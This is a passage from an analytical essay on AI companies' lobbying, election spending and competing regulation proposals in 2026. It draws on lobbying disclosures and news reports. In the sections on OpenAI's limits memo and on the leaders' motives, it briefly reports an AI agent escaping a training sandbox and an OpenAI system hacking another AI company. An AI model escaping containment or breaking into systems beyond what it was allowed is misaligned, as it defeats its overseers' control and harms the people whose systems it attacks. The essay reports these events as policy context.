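| 2026, third quarter | Part of a combined $7.5 million | Part of a combined $7.5 million |

Anthropic's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from LegiList, which reproduces the federal register, and the figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from the company's own filing (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic registered as a lobbying organization only in March 2024, so the estimates for 2023 presumably rest on reports from outside firms. The Washington Examiner gives the lower estimate for that year, and PowerMap (2026), a website on political influence, gives the higher one.

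OpenAI's quarterly figures through 2025 come from a weaker source, Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous compilation of public records. Its figures agree with other counts where they overlap, including PowerMap's totals for 2023 and 2024 and the first-quarter 2025 figure in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For 2026, OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from the Revolving Door Project, and its second-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's second-quarter figure comes from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

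The combined figure for the third quarter of 2026, which also includes the chipmaker Nvidia, comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO put the increase over the second quarter at 23%, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Issue One's second-quarter figures for the same companies add up to only $4.42 million.

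Double counting probably explains the gap. When a company hires an outside lobbying firm, the firm reports the fee as income and the company includes it in its own expenses, as the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) instructs. Adding the firms' reports to the company's own therefore counts the fees twice. Ithildin did this for OpenAI, and its "grand total" of about $6.95 million is 39% higher than the $5.01 million in the company's filings. POGO's implied second-quarter total exceeds the companies' filings by 38%. If POGO's growth rate is roughly right, the three companies' own filings for the third quarter would come to about $5.4 million.

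Both labs still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Axios put Google's second-quarter spending at $3.57 million, but that figure covers the whole company's interests and gives little indication of Google DeepMind's share.

Lobbying disclosures list subjects but not the company's position on them. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and more than a dozen bills, in wording that would be the same whether the company supported or opposed them. The amounts can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering the moratorium, Anthropic was the one trying to keep state laws in force, and its spending more than doubled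 while OpenAI's rose by only about a tenth.

Much of the spending had little to do with safety rules. In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it lobbied on defense procurement and acceptable use. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline for a time, according to Axios. OpenAI's second-quarter lobbying included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. A company with more business before the government will usually spend more on lobbying, whatever it thinks of regulation. The disclosures also leave out lobbying of state governments, where SB 1047 and SB 53 were decided.

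### Money in the 2026 elections

The sums in the 2026 elections were far larger. Much of the money went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups tied to the industry.

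That total combines money from opposing sides. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that prefers a single national framework to separate state laws. AI CERTs, a training company, cites estimates that the super PAC raised between $50 million and $125 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reported that Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee. Brockman's donations were personal and don't by themselves establish OpenAI's policy, though as the company's president he has a stake in how AI is regulated.

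Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. One of the group's first advertisements supported Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had led the effort to remove the moratorium (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*). A second gift in late July brought the total to $40 million (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

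Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's gifts show this is wrong, though they don't prove its motives are public-spirited. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Whether that is true of a proposed rule depends on what it would require and who would have to follow it.

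The two sides fought over a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

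## Renewed calls for regulation in 2026

While Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposing sides in the 2026 elections, the heads of the labs were moving closer together on regulation. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis called on 17 June for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. By mid-July, each had also published his own plan.

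### The plans of June and July

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the plans agreed on most of the main points. All three men wanted independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, instead of leaving developers to report on themselves. They wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They also preferred American leadership to a patchwork of state laws or competing national rules.

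This was a large change for OpenAI. Sixteen months earlier, Lehane had proposed voluntary model testing to the White House. A body that certifies models and can restrict access to them is much closer to the licensing agency Altman described to the Senate in 2023. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement that year without saying which laws he would accept, and he now had his own plan that others could hold him to.

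The three disagreed about how much power Washington should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The agency would enforce the test results, a job his 2023 proposal had not assigned to anyone. An industry body could certify models and publish its verdicts, but without legal backing it could not force a company to have its models tested.

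The agreement on state law was less new than it looked, because Amodei had already accepted in 2025 that a federal standard could replace state laws if the standard came first. Anthropic and OpenAI had split over the moratorium because of that question of timing, and their shared dislike of a patchwork of state laws doesn't settle it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that government moves too slowly to keep up with AI. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature from *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI models could hardly program, and now they did most of the programming at the leading labs. This is a good reason to start early, but also a reason to be careful about writing detailed rules into law, as Anthropic had argued over SB 1047.

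### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. This was a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Without a way to check, a lab that holds back has little assurance that its rivals are doing the same. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of signers at 1,134. About 120 current and former employees had supported SB 1047 two years earlier, although the labs were smaller then.

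In a September interview, Altman said of his 2023 testimony, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He had expected a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He attributed the inaction to the speed of the technology, the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation, and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big.

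All of that is plausible, but it leaves out OpenAI's part. In the intervening years, the company had opposed SB 1047 and asked for protection from state rules, and Altman had agreed with Cruz that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous". Congress might well have done nothing anyway, but OpenAI had not consistently asked it for binding rules.

On 12 September, Amodei asked for something beyond tests and standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because of how fast AI had advanced since the summer. His plan had three steps:

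- Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI development.
- The United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two depended on governments.

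*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their quick agreement is weak evidence that they would accept the same law, since nobody had yet proposed a specific pace.

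OpenAI followed with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, which called for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and a way to fit national and international standards together, with the United States in the lead. Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He was returning to the international part of his 2023 testimony, which OpenAI's 2025 submission had largely set aside to focus on competition with China.

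On 29 September, the labs signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, at the White House. Amodei said it encouraged companies across the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen described it as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei published an outline for a law two months later, whereas in 2023 he had asked the Senate for mandatory testing within days of that year's voluntary commitments.

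### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported on a leaked confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill showed what the company was asking lawmakers to enact, including details that an essay can leave open.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). The government would have to prove the danger, whereas the FAA requires a manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before anyone can fly it. Officials would have to learn of the danger, gather evidence and persuade a court before the developer released the model. Having to show that the risk is imminent makes this harder, because the danger from an unreleased model usually depends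 on what people later do with it.

The test resembles the condition of imminent catastrophic risk that Anthropic had sought for SB 1047, so the company's position on draft laws had been fairly stable. Amodei's public proposal for an agency that could block releases outright went further.

Anthropic's AI safety bill would not require evaluators to have a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would make it easier to find enough evaluators, but nobody would have vetted their competence or their independence from the companies whose models they examined. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

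Neely, an adviser on AI governance, credited Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, which he considered far more useful than voluntary principles. But he warned that a regulated company tends to propose standards it can meet. Anthropic may have wanted a stricter law and asked for what it thought a Republican Congress might pass. Even so, a bill that a company gives to legislators is better evidence of the law it is seeking than an essay by its chief executive.

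### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all called for limits on AI again. Amodei wanted legislation, Altman wanted limits that the labs would share, and Hassabis supported an international pact.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits were meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases, and argued that only a legal mandate could ensure every company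 complied, as VandeHei and Allen reported.

That power goes beyond the draft bill's court test, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside a company, or escape from it, before the company tries to release it. Amodei still rejected a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In July, Constantin had said that Amodei had urged a coordinated pause. Amodei may distinguish a general halt from a pause that all the leading developers join.

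Amodei also announced voluntary measures by Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

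These measures are real commercial sacrifices, but they are small compared with what Amodei wants the law to require. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed. The measures are therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up.

Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* in OpenAI's name as well as their own, so the memo counts as company policy. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They also wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrendered human control.

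Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this the week before and published the company's own scores. A single number would let labs compare models without agreeing on a long list of tests. But OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well the company's models predicted its own code, so the labs would first need to agree on a common text. Someone would also have to work out how dangerous a model with a given score might be. Altman and Brockman partly acknowledged this by tying the first threshold to whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

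Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman's memo did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Altman had addressed the last two points in 2023, when he proposed a federal agency that would enforce standards and could revoke a lab's license.

Landymore sarcastically suggested that Altman could act on his own worry. OpenAI's answer is that a cautious lab will fall behind unless its rivals accept the same rules. After an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment) in September, OpenAI temporarily halted training and tests of its strongest models, and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This disadvantage explains why OpenAI wants common limits. It is also a reason to make those limits law, because the labs that would gain most from ignoring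 voluntary limits are the least likely to agree to them.

Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". His statement was the least specific of the three, and probably no lab leader would reject the principle.

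| Proposal in 2026 | Form | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground in the three plans, June and July | A single US-led standards body | The body could restrict access to dangerous models |
| Amodei's own plan | Federal regulation | A federal agency could block a release |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary agreement | The companies themselves |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Federal law | A judge, if the Commerce Department proved an imminent catastrophic risk |
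| Amodei's Part 2, November | Federal law | The government could block training or release |
| Altman and Brockman's memo, November | Limits shared among labs | Left open |
| Pact endorsed by Hassabis, November | International agreement | Left open |

### The response in Washington

President Trump led the opposition. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, mostly deferred to the White House. Democrats pressed for more regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who had questioned Altman in 2023, opened an investigation into OpenAI after one of its AI systems hacked another AI company. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress could pass AI legislation when it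 had not managed to pass a budget.

The administration preferred to act without legislation. Axios reported that it did not plan to publish its framework for reviewing some advanced models before their release. Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The White House also arranged the September accord and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded.

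Cooperation with the government was voluntary in that no statute required it, but labs had reason to cooperate. The Pentagon official Emil Michael vowed to impose export controls on labs that did not, according to a headline in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Export controls had already taken Anthropic's models offline for a time in June. The public had little way of knowing what officials had asked for.

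The leaders' repeated warnings did not persuade Washington. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials were losing patience with the leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. Amodei's November outline was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and "no real enforcement".

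### Why the leaders called for rules again

The leaders say they renewed their calls for regulation because AI had become more dangerous, and by the autumn there was plenty of evidence that it had. OpenAI's systems had broken into another company and escaped a sandbox. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although experts considered the computing power it required impractical. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released.

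The explanation also fits what the leaders said in 2023. Amodei had warned the Senate that AI might enable biological attacks within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. Altman had wanted licenses for models approaching AGI, and such models were now much closer. Hype is a poor explanation for delaying a model or pausing its training, though skeptics can argue that companies advertise their products by warning of their power, and Amodei acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of hype. The danger explains less about OpenAI's change between May 2025, when Altman supported a light-touch framework, and July 2026, because the sandbox escape and the leaders' call for a slowdown came later.

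Political pressure may account for some of that change. By September, candidates such as Jon Ossoff were demanding sweeping action, and Barack Obama was urging Democrats with presidential ambitions to develop a clear plan for AI. A company that expects the public to insist on some regulation does better to help write it than to oppose every bill. But the people in power in 2026 were mostly unreceptive, and lab leaders who only wanted to please the administration would have been unlikely to call for a slowdown that the president described as a conspiracy. Political pressure explains OpenAI's support for some rules better than it explains Amodei's demand that the government be able to stop training.

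The administration's conduct gave companies another motive to seek regulation. In June, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A published law with a court test would protect a lab from sudden export controls. This motive fits the timing of the summer plans well and does not require executives to have changed their minds about safety, but it does not explain why anyone would also ask for limits on the speed of AI development.

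David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He argued that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that large labs could absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family". An audit might cost Anthropic a negligible share of its revenue, while a firm that builds dozens of small custom models for business customers could face the same cost many times over. At least one smaller developer supports the objection. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Cohere among the competitors that pushed back against the leading companies' proposals.

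Whether Sacks is right depends on which models a law would cover. The summer plans targeted a small class of the most powerful models, and a law with that scope would not cover most custom models. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. A law that exempts small models would avoid most of the costs Sacks describes but would not address those risks. Extending it to small models would do some of the harm to small firms that he predicts.

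The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would make the lab with the strongest model wait before using its lead to build the next one. In late 2026, Anthropic was one of the labs with the most to lose from such a delay. But the rule could also protect the leaders' positions if every competitor had to wait. Sacks's suspicion applies better to the draft bill, since Anthropic itself chose the threshold at which a court could block its models.
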